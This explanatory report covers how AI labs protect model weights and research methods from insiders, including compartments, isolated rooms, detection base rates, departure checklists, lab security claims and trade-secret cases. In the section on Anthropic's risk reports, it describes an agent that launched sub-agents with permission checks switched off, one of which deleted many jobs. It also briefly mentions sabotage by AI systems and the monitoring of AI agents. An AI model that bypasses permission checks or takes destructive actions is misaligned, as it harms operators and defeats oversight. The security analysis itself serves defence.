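| ISL1 | Attack-detection software on important computers; test versions of models kept off the public internet | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted devices; formal exit procedures | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; an insider-threat programme; no personal devices or removable storage for AI research; data loss prevention | Noticeable |
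| ISL4 | Two people for the most sensitive insights; separate encryption keys for each compartment; networks cut off from the internet; travel and publication reviews | Likely to reshape the organisation |
| ISL5 | No remote work on insights; vetting similar to a government clearance; staff confined to one top compartment; possibly housing on site | Likely to reshape the organisation |

The insider-threat programme at ISL3 screens new staff, carries out spot checks and monitors how people use sensitive systems. Below ISL3, the scale relies mostly on training, sensible sharing and removing access when people leave.

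### Dividing research into compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting insights. They illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how her choices affect another team's secret training recipe.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the engineer saves it on her laptop. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs, because company norms discourage sharing more. At ISL3, the two teams are formal compartments with codenames. Someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary, it goes through a logged channel, and monitoring software flags the transfer because it is the first between the two teams.

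At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the engineer's copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all of her team's servers still cannot read the recipe. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between buildings on a storage device.

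At every level from ISL2 up, Dr. Chen learns only what somebody else thought relevant. She can't notice when a detail outside the summary explains a failure in her own work. Nobody knows what she would have noticed, so the harm is hard to measure and security staff may underestimate it.

Compartments don't protect an idea small enough to fit in the summary. An AI coding assistant that can search the lab's whole repository may also reveal one team's methods to another unless its permissions match those of the person using it. In a small company, one person may need access to most compartments, as someone with Li's broad job at xAI would have needed.

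### Isolated rooms and machines

At ISL4, machines that run the most sensitive methods are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. Staff leave their phones outside certain rooms, and guards or scanners check people on the way out. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes stricter secure areas, with double doors that admit one person at a time, no windows except where safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

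These rooms address the methods that the three controls handled worst in the court cases. To photograph a screen, someone would have to smuggle in a camera. To use a hidden recorder like the one at OpenAI, they would have to get it past the checks at the door and keep a second person in the room from noticing it.

Isolation is the most burdensome of these measures. Engineers can't look something up online, call a colleague in another city or finish a task from home. Buildings take years to plan, and at ISL5 the rules allow no exceptions, even when a critical system is down.

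It is not complete protection either. The security company ESET counted 17 sets of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. An engineer who has spent a year on a method can also explain it from memory. Searches at the door cannot prevent this, though travel limits and shared housing at ISL5 reduce the opportunities for it.

### Where xAI's three items fall on the scale

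RAND's report on weights assigns levels to two of the three protections, with disk encryption at level two and NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent" at level three. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list full-disk encryption at ISL2, though their discussion of ISL1 also mentions disk encryption among the basics. At ISL3, they want the lab to manage encryption centrally and be able to prove that each device complies.

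SOC 2 does not appear in RAND's overview tables for levels one to three, so where it fits has to be inferred. Level two for model weights requires external reviews, and a SOC 2 Type II examination could serve as one. But companies write their own controls and choose which systems the examination covers, so a SOC 2 report alone doesn't show that a lab meets any level.

Complying with SP 800-171 does not put a lab at level three either. The standard is one of about 40 entries in RAND's overview of that level, which also includes multiparty authorisation, restricted interfaces to the weights and an insider-threat programme. A lab could have all three of xAI's items and still have none of these other measures. Anthropic, which already listed a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation in May 2025, was at or slightly below level three in assessments the Financial Times reported this December.

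### Whether the top levels are worth the cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that ISL4 and ISL5 involve major trade-offs and may require government help. Protecting insights disrupts more work than protecting weights because it restricts conversations and documents that everyone uses. A lab whose rules put off good researchers may fall behind even if nothing is stolen.

The experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in particular organisations. Their views on physical measures partly followed their careers. Some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded rooms, while most people with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states.

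Whether strict compartments are worthwhile depends on what a thief would take. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a method that saves 10% of computing is equivalent to about five weeks of ordinary progress. If strict compartments slowed a lab's research by 10%, the lab would lose about five weeks every year, so protecting that one method would hardly justify them.

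A thief who takes a whole repository gets hundreds of methods and a record of what failed. If that closed a one-year gap, the same 10% slowdown would seem reasonable, provided that the measures prevented the theft. A rival can also apply stolen methods to every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it only one model, which becomes outdated. Defenders of strict measures add that the theft of some methods, such as those that make dangerous capabilities cheaper, would harm the public as well as the lab.

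A lab also has reason to prepare early without committing to the restrictions, because the measures that take longest to put in place will come too late if it waits until it needs them. Thiergart and colleagues expect the need to be greatest once AI systems do most of a lab's research. By then, limits on human staff might also slow the work less.

A lab can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab at level four for weights and ISL2 for insights. Such a lab would have no formal insider-threat programme for the people who know its methods, so ISL3 is a better minimum for a lab worried about its own engineers. Level four makes sense sooner for the weights, because most of its restrictions fall on the few people who handle them.

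## Detecting copying and handling departures

The insider-threat programme in RAND's ISL3 has to distinguish theft from ordinary copying. Engineers download, move and archive code all day, and a thief does the same things with the same permissions. A lab has its best chance of telling the two apart when someone is about to leave.

### What the tools record

Endpoint agents are programs on each laptop that record which software runs, which files it opens and what it sends to websites or USB drives. Data loss prevention (DLP) software searches file contents for keywords, labels or patterns and can block a transfer. Network and cloud logs come from other machines, such as the server that hosts the code. Behaviour analytics combines these records, estimates what is normal for each person and flags anything unusual.

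Suppose an engineer clones a repository she uses daily, downloading all its files and their history, and later uploads the copy to a personal cloud account.

| Tool | Record of the clone | Record of the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent | Git, the version-control program, ran and wrote thousands of files | A browser read the files and sent data to an outside site |
| DLP content rules | Usually nothing, since the code stayed on company systems | An alert, if the files still match a rule |
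| Code host's log | Her account, the repository and the time | Nothing |
| Network log | A connection to the code host | A large transfer to a cloud service |
| Behaviour analytics | A normal event for her | An alert, if the size, hour or destination is unusual for her |

The clone record would look the same if she had just received a new laptop. She may not need to clone anything, because people who work in a repository every day normally already have a complete copy. In that case the theft starts with the upload, which the code host does not record.

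Code hosts also keep less than a security team might expect. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* describes the entry for a clone only as "A repository was cloned." GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* includes the number of bytes sent, which would help an analyst tell a full clone from a small update. According to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*, GitHub keeps most audit records for up to six months but deletes Git events after seven days. That is shorter than the 17 days for which the alleged copying at xAI went unnoticed.

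A lab can keep Git events longer by streaming them to its own storage. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that the stream covers only activity after an administrator turns it on, and that pausing it for three weeks or more loses the events from that period. Administrators of self-hosted servers can turn off Git events in the audit log, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*. An auditor can check all of this by asking for the record of a clone from three months ago.

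DLP rules work best on files with a recognisable form, such as documents marked "confidential". Ding got past Google's rules by changing the form of the files. Google also logged transfers to outside platforms, as TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* describes, but the logs didn't trigger an alarm. A researcher's description of a training method in her own words probably won't match any rule.

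Some ways of taking data leave little for these tools to record. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) counts the ways data left organisations in cases collected by CERT, an insider-threat research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Email was the most common, with 141 incidents, followed by removable media with 90, paper with 80, the web with 61 and speech with 42.

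Behaviour analytics can detect copying that matches no content rule, but *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that behavioural detectors used alone "alert far too often". The detectors became precise when the system gave rare signals more weight and added up the signals for each person. For example, a large download at night might count for little until the same account also creates an archive and connects to a new cloud service.

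Language models can do some of this piecing together. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test on synthetic company records, all ten models reconstructed the trail of an insider who copied files in bulk, put them in an archive and moved it. One model also raised false alarms about repository cloning. Eight flagged the sign-in of an employee who was the victim of a phone scam.

Detection is harder on real data. *ADR* (2026) reports on a live system that monitors AI agents' sessions, not staff. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts that reached them to be real, 17% real but harmless, and 49% false. Many of the false alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, often involving large codebases, which staff at an AI lab also work with all the time.

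### Why most alarms are false

*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes malicious insider behaviour as rare, intermittent and hidden among normal activity. Rarity alone can make most of a good detector's alarms false.

A lab has 2,000 engineers who each work 250 days a year, or 500,000 engineer-days. On five of those days, somebody steals code. The detector catches 80% of thefts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent days. If N is the number of engineer-days, n the days with theft, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

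dn / (dn + f(N − n)).

Now suppose the lab applies the same detector only to the last 30 working days of the 200 engineers who leave that year, and that four of the five thefts happen in that period.

| | All engineers | Leavers only |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer-days | 500,000 | 6,000 |
| Days with theft | 5 | 4 |
| True alarms | 4 | About 3 |
| False alarms | About 500 | About 6 |
| Share of alarms that are real | Under 1% | About a third |

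Five hundred false alarms a year is two per working day, which one analyst could handle. But an analyst who closes 125 false alarms for every real one will get used to closing alarms. If the false alarms are spread randomly across the 2,000 engineers, more than 400 engineers will wrongly come under suspicion at least once a year.

For half the alarms across all engineers to be real, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 125,000. Requiring two signals at once could achieve that if the signals were independent, but they seldom are. For example, an engineer setting up a new laptop may trigger both the large-download and large-archive signals.

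If the lab restricts the search, it will also miss the fifth theft, by someone who is not leaving. It also has to know who is leaving. Thirty working days is six weeks, so if engineers give two weeks' notice, four of those weeks have passed before the lab can start, and it needs logs that cover them.

The assumption that 2% of leavers (four in 200) steal something may be too low. BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022) reports a figure that the security vendor DTEX based on hundreds of its investigations. At 12%, with one day of theft each, the detector would give about 19 true alarms and six false ones. Another vendor, Cyberhaven, found that 9.4% of 1.4 million workers took data within six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds insiders are a bigger data exposure risk* (2022). Source code made up 13.8% of the data in Cyberhaven's study.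 Both companies sell products that address data theft, and neither the 12% nor the 9.4% figure is specific to AI labs.

### When insiders take data

The study with the most fully explained method is *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013). It began with 93 cases from CERT's collection, which draws on US court records. In 26 of them, the insider stole before leaving, the employer found out afterwards, and the records gave exact dates for the last theft and the departure.

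In 1,000 data sets simulated from a curve fitted to those 26 intervals, about 70% of last thefts fell within 60 days of departure, and just over 30% within the final three weeks. In an earlier set of 48 cases, over half the insiders had stolen at least some information within 30 days of leaving.

The curve gives the chance that the last theft falls within w days of departure as roughly 1 − 0.98^w. For the six weeks in the example, a more exact version of the formula gives nearly 60%, not the 80% the example assumed. Even so, more than a quarter of the alarms about departing employees would be real.

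Moore and colleagues call the results preliminary. The sample is small, the curve fits it poorly, and all the cases went through US courts. They measured the last theft, so someone who copied files in the final week may have started a year earlier. The 70% is the share of thefts that fall inside the period, and an analyst still has to recognise them. The vendor Fasoo reports the figure differently, citing CERT for the claim that 70% of thefts occur within 30 days of a resignation announcement.

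More recent figures come mostly from vendors. Cyberhaven's *Insider Risk Incident Response Playbook* reports a sharp rise in data movement in the 30 days before and after notice. FTI Consulting's *IP Theft in the Cloud Era*, from January 2026, cites a Cyberhaven report that the first measurable signs appear 200 days before departure. Both can be true, since a few early transfers may precede a late rush. Cyberhaven also advertises a 720% spike before layoffs, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted, because people who expect to lose their jobs also copy personal files such as family photos and payslips.

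Even a 200-day review would have missed Ding's main uploads, which ended about seven months before he resigned, but it would have covered his last-minute download.

### A departure procedure

Gardner and colleagues recommend a checklist in which every task has a person to do it, a person to verify it, a deadline and a space for initials. *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024), from the US government's Interagency Security Committee, likewise calls for planning before, during and after a separation. For a lab, the order of the tasks matters as much as which tasks are on the checklist.

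1. Review before accepting notice, where possible. A lab cannot refuse a resignation, but it can check recent transfers before it agrees a last day. For a dismissal, it can finish the check before the meeting. A lab that checks later may have already let a thief work out a month's notice with full access. According to xAI's complaint, Li copied files three days before he resigned, so a same-day check could have found the transfer.

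2. Look back over past activity. Gardner and colleagues advise reviewing at least 30 days before and after departure, and 90 days where the data exists. Software may not reach that far. Microsoft's insider risk product looks back at most 90 days, and only ten for email, according to Microsoft's *Insider risk management limits*. Email was the commonest route in CERT's cases, so a lab should keep its own copy of the mail logs. If this step waits until after the last day, the lab can no longer put questions to a current employee.

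3. Cut access. On the day of notice, the lab can remove access to weights and to projects that the engineer will not be handing over. The rest should end on the last day or, in a dismissal, during the meeting. Shared passwords and service accounts need changing if the person was an administrator. In one CERT case, a dismissed director of information technology used his old administrator account about a month later to delete roughly 1,000 files.

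Engineers who learn that they will lose all access as soon as they give notice have a reason to copy what they want beforehand.

4. Recover devices. Somebody should compare what comes back with the inventory, and make a copy of the drive before wiping it. A chemical company in another CERT case examined a departing scientist's laptop and then gave it back to him. The next day he copied more than 500 documents from it to an external drive.

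5. Close tokens and personal sync. The lab cancels saved sign-ins on its servers, including any on the engineer's own phone and any keys she created for AI agents. It also disconnects work folders from personal cloud accounts. If this comes late, a phone at home can go on receiving company email and chat after the laptop is back in the office.

6. Hold an exit interview. The interviewer repeats the engineer's confidentiality obligations, asks for any remaining documents and raises specific transfers from the review. An interviewer who goes first has nothing specific to ask. xAI's complaint shows the limits of a signature, since it alleges that Li signed a statement that he had returned everything. Gardner and colleagues also advise telling colleagues that the person has left, without giving the reason, so that nobody shares secrets by mistake.

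7. Keep the logs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. The guide cites research in which containing an insider incident took 81 days on average, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). A company has three years to sue under the federal trade-secret statute, counted from when it discovered the theft or reasonably should have, as National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft* explains. A lab that deletes its logs after 90 days could still have the right to sue but little evidence.

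The procedure depends on the security team learning of a departure promptly. In Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates*, the policy for departing users starts scoring people only after a trigger, which can be a resignation date from the personnel system or the deletion of the user's account. A lab that relies on account deletion will start scoring people only after they have left.

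### The costs of watching staff

Records of what employees do on their computers are personal data under European law. Gardner and colleagues note that, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, employers should collect only what they need and may not be free to reuse personnel records gathered for another purpose. They add that a former employee can ask the company to delete data it no longer needs, which conflicts with keeping logs for years. A reasonable compromise is to keep records where the review found something and delete the rest on a fixed schedule.

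US privacy rules vary by state. Moore and colleagues recommend that staff consent to reviews as a condition of employment and that the lab treat everyone leaving consistently and fairly. Labour law applies too. In Germany, an elected works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. US law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union, so a lab that used its monitoring to find organisers would risk breaking the law.

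#### Trust

Gardner and colleagues describe a Carnegie Mellon survey in which people who run insider risk programmes were significantly concerned that controls could infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive good staff away. The same guide says most insiders who cause harm began as loyal employees and changed under personal or professional stress, so it recommends fair treatment and support alongside monitoring. This seems right, though an engineer with a $7 million share sale and a job offer may already be treated fairly and well supported.

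Some monitoring products make the problem worse. Microsoft's template for "risky users" can start scoring a person's activity after a poor performance review or a demotion. By default the software replaces names with pseudonyms, which protects people from casual curiosity. But an engineer who argued with her manager about safety and then got a bad review would be watched more closely because of the review.

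#### Whistleblowers

An engineer who copies test results to show a regulator that her lab misled the public leaves much the same trail as a thief, and software cannot tell her purpose from the logs. US trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but she may not want to risk her career on how the company interprets the statute. An alert sent to the manager she is complaining about would expose her.

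A lab can reduce this risk by sending alerts to a small team outside the engineer's management and requiring a lawyer's approval before anyone learns the engineer's name. It can also tell staff which reporting channels it does not monitor. These steps will not reassure everyone, because the lab still owns the logs.

#### What defenders of monitoring reply

The Frontier Model Forum recommends tools that monitor user behaviour, log actions and detect anomalies. One argument for these tools is that without them, organisations investigate only after they suspect somebody. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, argues that organisations need to understand behaviour continuously, "before a concern becomes a breach". Ding's months of uploads support his point about the danger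 of waiting. The base-rate calculation is an argument against constantly scrutinising everybody, but a defender can log everyone's activity and have people read the logs only for leavers and for very strong signals.

Mika Aalto, the head of a security training company, told SecureWorld that looking for insider threats means finding "needles in boxes of needles". He criticised "fear-based monitoring" and prefers coaching. Labs already do some of this. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI's training includes a story about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground, and that the company tells staff to wipe their whiteboards and use screen protectors on public transport. Such training intrudes little on privacy and covers conversations, which software mostly doesn't. But it is aimed at people who might be tricked, and does nothing about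 an engineer who has decided to steal.

Google is the clearest example of a company changing its mind about openness. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that open environments "will become more constrained", Mint reported in February 2026. Google restricts where employees' badges work and has engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside computers and phones are banned. In summer 2025 it told staff that it was limiting third-party applications and AI systems.

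Google also says its controls have allowed thieves to be caught and brought to justice. This happened with Ding, but only long after his uploads began. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, told Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that such theft is hard to catch without "a camera that is always watching employees". With its restricted rooms, Google instead tries to make the most valuable material harder to carry out.

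## Judging what a lab says about its security

Outsiders cannot see Google's restricted rooms or most of the monitoring that other labs do. Customers, investors and regulators usually have to rely on a lab's certificates, its safety policy for its most capable models and sometimes a court filing. These documents have different purposes, so a lab can look well protected in its certificates while admitting serious gaps in its safety policy.

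### What five labs publish

Certificates mostly concern the products a lab sells. For its commercial products, Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports and certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. The scope of the SOC 2 report is clearer from the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which describes Claude's business version and developer platform as running in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". That environment handles customers' requests. The document does not mention the clusters where Anthropic trains its next model, and the usual SOC 2 boundary would exclude them.

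An outsider can check some of what a lab says about its security. For example, Anthropic publishes its ISO 42001 certificate on its website, and the certificate was issued by Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body.

Safety policies deal with the models themselves and specify which safeguards a model needs once it becomes capable of serious harm. Companies write them voluntarily or to satisfy new laws. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies revise these policies often, so an older text may be out of date. Anthropic's went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026.

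The table lists these policies and their years beside the certificates. A dagger marks a statement that an outsider cannot check from public documents.

| Lab | Outside assessments | Stated aim for protecting weights | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type II for the systems that serve customers; ISO 27001 and 42001 | Safe from most non-state attackers † (2026) | Excludes those with access to systems that process weights |
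| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II for its developer platform and business versions of ChatGPT; ISO 27001 | Its own "High" standard, not a RAND level † (2025) | Says it has an insider-risk programme † |
| Google DeepMind | SOC 2, ISO 27001 and 42001 for Google's cloud business, which sells Gemini | Recommends RAND levels two to four, depending on the model's abilities (2025) | No separate standard in the framework; restricted rooms for sensitive work † |
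| Meta | None cited in its framework | For the riskiest models, access for a few experts and security as far as commercially practicable † (2025) | No separate standard in the framework |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type II, with no scope given † | Safe from a "motivated non-state actor" † (2025) | Staff training, background checks and a written policy † |

xAI published its framework in the month in which it says it discovered Li's copying. An engineer who leaves for a rival is a motivated non-state actor on any ordinary reading, although xAI may have been thinking of outside hackers. A reader should ask a lab which of the two it means.

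xAI also appears to be the only one of the five to cite SP 800-171 as protection for its own secrets. Google's cloud business helps customers who must follow the standard, which is a different matter. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its security programme incorporates standards from SP 800-53, but it did not name a baseline. By February 2026 its wording was that it had "attempted to broadly align" with SOC 2 Type 2 and the two ISO standards. Both phrases are as vague as xAI's "as a baseline".

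Anthropic publishes far more about weight security than the other labs, so the rest of this comparison has to focus on Anthropic. A lab that publishes little gives critics less to examine, but that isn't evidence that its security is better.

### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The security measures in ASL-3 are meant to protect model weights against most attackers.

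Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided insiders into two groups. "Basic" insider risk comes from people who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" insider risk comes from people who have permanent access or can request temporary access. The names are misleading because the groups depend on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker with no such access would be a basic insider.

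Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers, excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working under pressure from a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard therefore does not cover the people who could copy the weights most easily. Anthropic made this change eight days before it activated the standard.

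Anthropic's reason, given in the policy's change log, was that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not call for protection against the few employees able to steal the model. The weapons scenario involves large numbers of users getting a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone) than through theft. These employees would add little to that risk. Anthropic also considered a second danger, AI systems that can do AI research, and concluded that the main threat there was sabotage by the systems themselves.

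This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it does not help a reader who cares about intellectual property. One employee selling the weights to one rival would hardly change the risk of an attack but could cost Anthropic a great deal.

Anthropic later gave a different reason, saying in its February 2026 risk report that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the first implies that the protection was unnecessary and the second that it was out of reach. Someone who had read only the first would have been more reassured than the second justifies.

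#### The dispute over cloud companies

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* made a narrower criticism, about Anthropic's promise of protection against corporate espionage teams. According to the post, these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies run Claude on their own servers, so their staff have physical access to the machines that hold the weights. If a senior executive at one of them wanted the weights, the post argues, Anthropic probably could not stop the staff from taking them.

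Defenders of the policy can reply that people with authorised access pose the same problem whoever employs them, so a cloud company's administrators are sophisticated insiders and the exclusion covers them too. They can add that ASL-3 does not address the threat of a large listed company stealing a partner's model, and that the company would risk criminal charges.

The critic has the stronger argument about wording. Version 2.2 listed "internal employees" as a group, and few readers would take that to include another company's technicians. The defenders are probably right about the size of the risk for now, though the incentive to steal the weights grows with their value. The February 2026 report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access and does not specify whether they must work for Anthropic. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including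 protection against insiders, but the public cannot see how it checks that they do.

#### The current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer gives a fixed list of controls for each level, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It now has one column for what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do.

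Both columns cover insiders at the stage when AI can automate AI research. Under the industry column, even malicious employees with the highest access should not be much better able to cause a catastrophe. The suggested measures are compartmentalization, monitoring and controls that apply to everyone up to the chief executive, and security at roughly RAND's level four. In the company column, Anthropic promises to keep comprehensive logs of critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry column on its own.

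It is easy to confuse what a lab commits to with what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the new version partly because he read it as requiring security against insiders. It does not require this for today's models, because Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which still don't cover sophisticated insiders. His complaint about the new structure is stronger. He expected Anthropic to try hard to do at least what it says everyone should be required to do, and he did not see the structure leading to that.

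*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary, notes that the company again put sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that no frontier developer is currently secure against them.

### Controls a reader can see and caveats a reader cannot

A lab can exclude a group from its security standard and still have controls that affect that group. The February report listed ten controls on weights, and at least four would hinder an engineer with legitimate access. Anthropic had already described two of these, egress limits and two-person approval, in 2025. The other two block weights from being written to storage outside the company's perimeter and collect logs centrally for automated analysis. The remaining six mostly guard against outsiders or stolen accounts. For example, privileged users must sign in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail if the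 request comes from an unapproved network.

The August report listed the same ten measures. According to the practitioner's summary, Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A reader worried about insiders might consider egress limits, two-person approval and central monitoring the most important. If the six had been chosen at random, the chance that none of those three had a redacted caveat would be one in 30. The February version has a redaction note on two-person approval.

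Redaction is reasonable because a public list of weaknesses would help thieves. Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees. Its policy calls for outside reviewers who see everything, but outside review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers models able to automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review of all or part of a report. The review the Trust requests may stay private. Without a public review, readers depend on Anthropic's judgement about which caveats matter.

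The August report also described an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its after-the-fact monitoring of AI use still did not cover every employee on sensitive clusters. An insider who used an agent to copy files on such a cluster might delete nothing, and so might not be noticed.

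Anthropic has set dated goals to close gaps of this kind. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, it aims by 1 January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for issues including worrying behaviour by insiders. A wider programme to harden its internal systems has a target of July 2027. These are public goals, not binding commitments. The roadmap is partly redacted, but it usefully records changes. In May, for instance, Anthropic moved one deadline for research into isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September and explained why.

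Other recent changes would limit what one engineer can do. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The post does not give the number of accounts before or after, so a cut from 1,000 to 900 would fit the description as well as a cut from 1,000 to 20.

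On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, may extend the delay if progress is not satisfactory by January. A delay is expensive, so it is better evidence of seriousness than a statement of intent, but outsiders cannot tell from it which weaknesses the company is fixing.

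### What the three controls do in court

xAI's list served a legal purpose. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the US federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The measures need not have worked, since otherwise no company that had suffered a theft could sue.

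Courts consider cost and circumstances when deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions to protect its secrets. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), which predates the federal statute, a maker of printing presses stored drawings of its parts in a vault and made employees sign agreements, but let suppliers keep copies. A lower court dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it, reasoning that tighter precautions would have cost Rockwell money and slowed its work, and that a jury should weigh those drawbacks against the extra protection. A lab could similarly argue that locking down its code repository would slow its research. Its opponent could answer that secrets worth billions of dollars justify more expense than drawings of printing-press parts.

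InteliClear licensed software for tracking securities trades to a customer that later built its own. In *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers California found enough evidence for a trial, citing InteliClear's encryption of its source code and its requirement that customers keep the software confidential. The encryption kept the code from the customer accused of taking it. Full-disk encryption on an engineer's laptop does not keep the files from that engineer, so it may carry less weight against an employee than its place on xAI's list suggests.

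In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals* (2019), a maker of grinding discs sued over its former president's move to a competitor. The federal court in Chicago refused an injunction, largely because the company had done almost nothing to protect the information. It had no confidentiality agreement with him and no confidentiality policy, and it kept the files on a shared drive with few restrictions on staff access.

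xAI's list looks easily sufficient by the standard of these cases. The agreements, policies and access limits probably matter more to a judge than the three technical items. A SOC 2 report helps most if it covered the system where the secret was stored. Otherwise the opposing lawyer can point out that the auditor checked, for example, the customer database when the stolen file was in the research cluster. A lab that cites SP 800-171 takes a similar risk, because it may have to hand over its security plan and its list of unfinished work, which would show how much of the standard it had put in place.

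Ding's case shows that a company can take reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets and still fail. Criminal law on trade-secret theft uses the same definition of a trade secret as the civil statute, so the jury could convict him only if it accepted that Google had taken reasonable measures. Yet he had copied files for almost a year without setting off Google's data loss prevention software.

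Anthropic should not lose legal protection for being candid about the threat from sophisticated insiders. An engineer with access to the weights has signed an agreement and knows that they are secret, and the law is the remedy for theft that technical controls don't prevent.

#### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI "with prejudice", so xAI cannot file the same claims again. She had dismissed an earlier version in February. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She called further attempts "futile".

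The court based its ruling on the missing link to OpenAI, not on xAI's security, so the ruling is not a judgement for or against SOC 2, SP 800-171 or disk encryption. The case against Li himself is separate.

The result shows that an owner who proves it took reasonable measures must still connect the secret to the defendant. xAI's logs could record files leaving a laptop, but no control on xAI's own systems could record what happened to them afterwards. To recover from a rival, a company needs evidence from the rival's side of the transfer.

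### What the law asks about weights

Trade-secret law allows a company to protect its secrets badly and accept the consequences, but newer AI laws require more of the largest developers because stolen model weights could endanger the public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". Developers therefore have to address insiders, though the law sets no minimum level of protection. Anthropic says the framework it published under the law covers how it protects model weights. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and security.

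SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about following the framework. According to Anthropic, companies that break their framework's commitments face monetary penalties. This partly fills the gap left by voluntary use of SP 800-171, because a lab that writes the standard into its California framework could be fined, as well as embarrassed, for falsely claiming to follow it.

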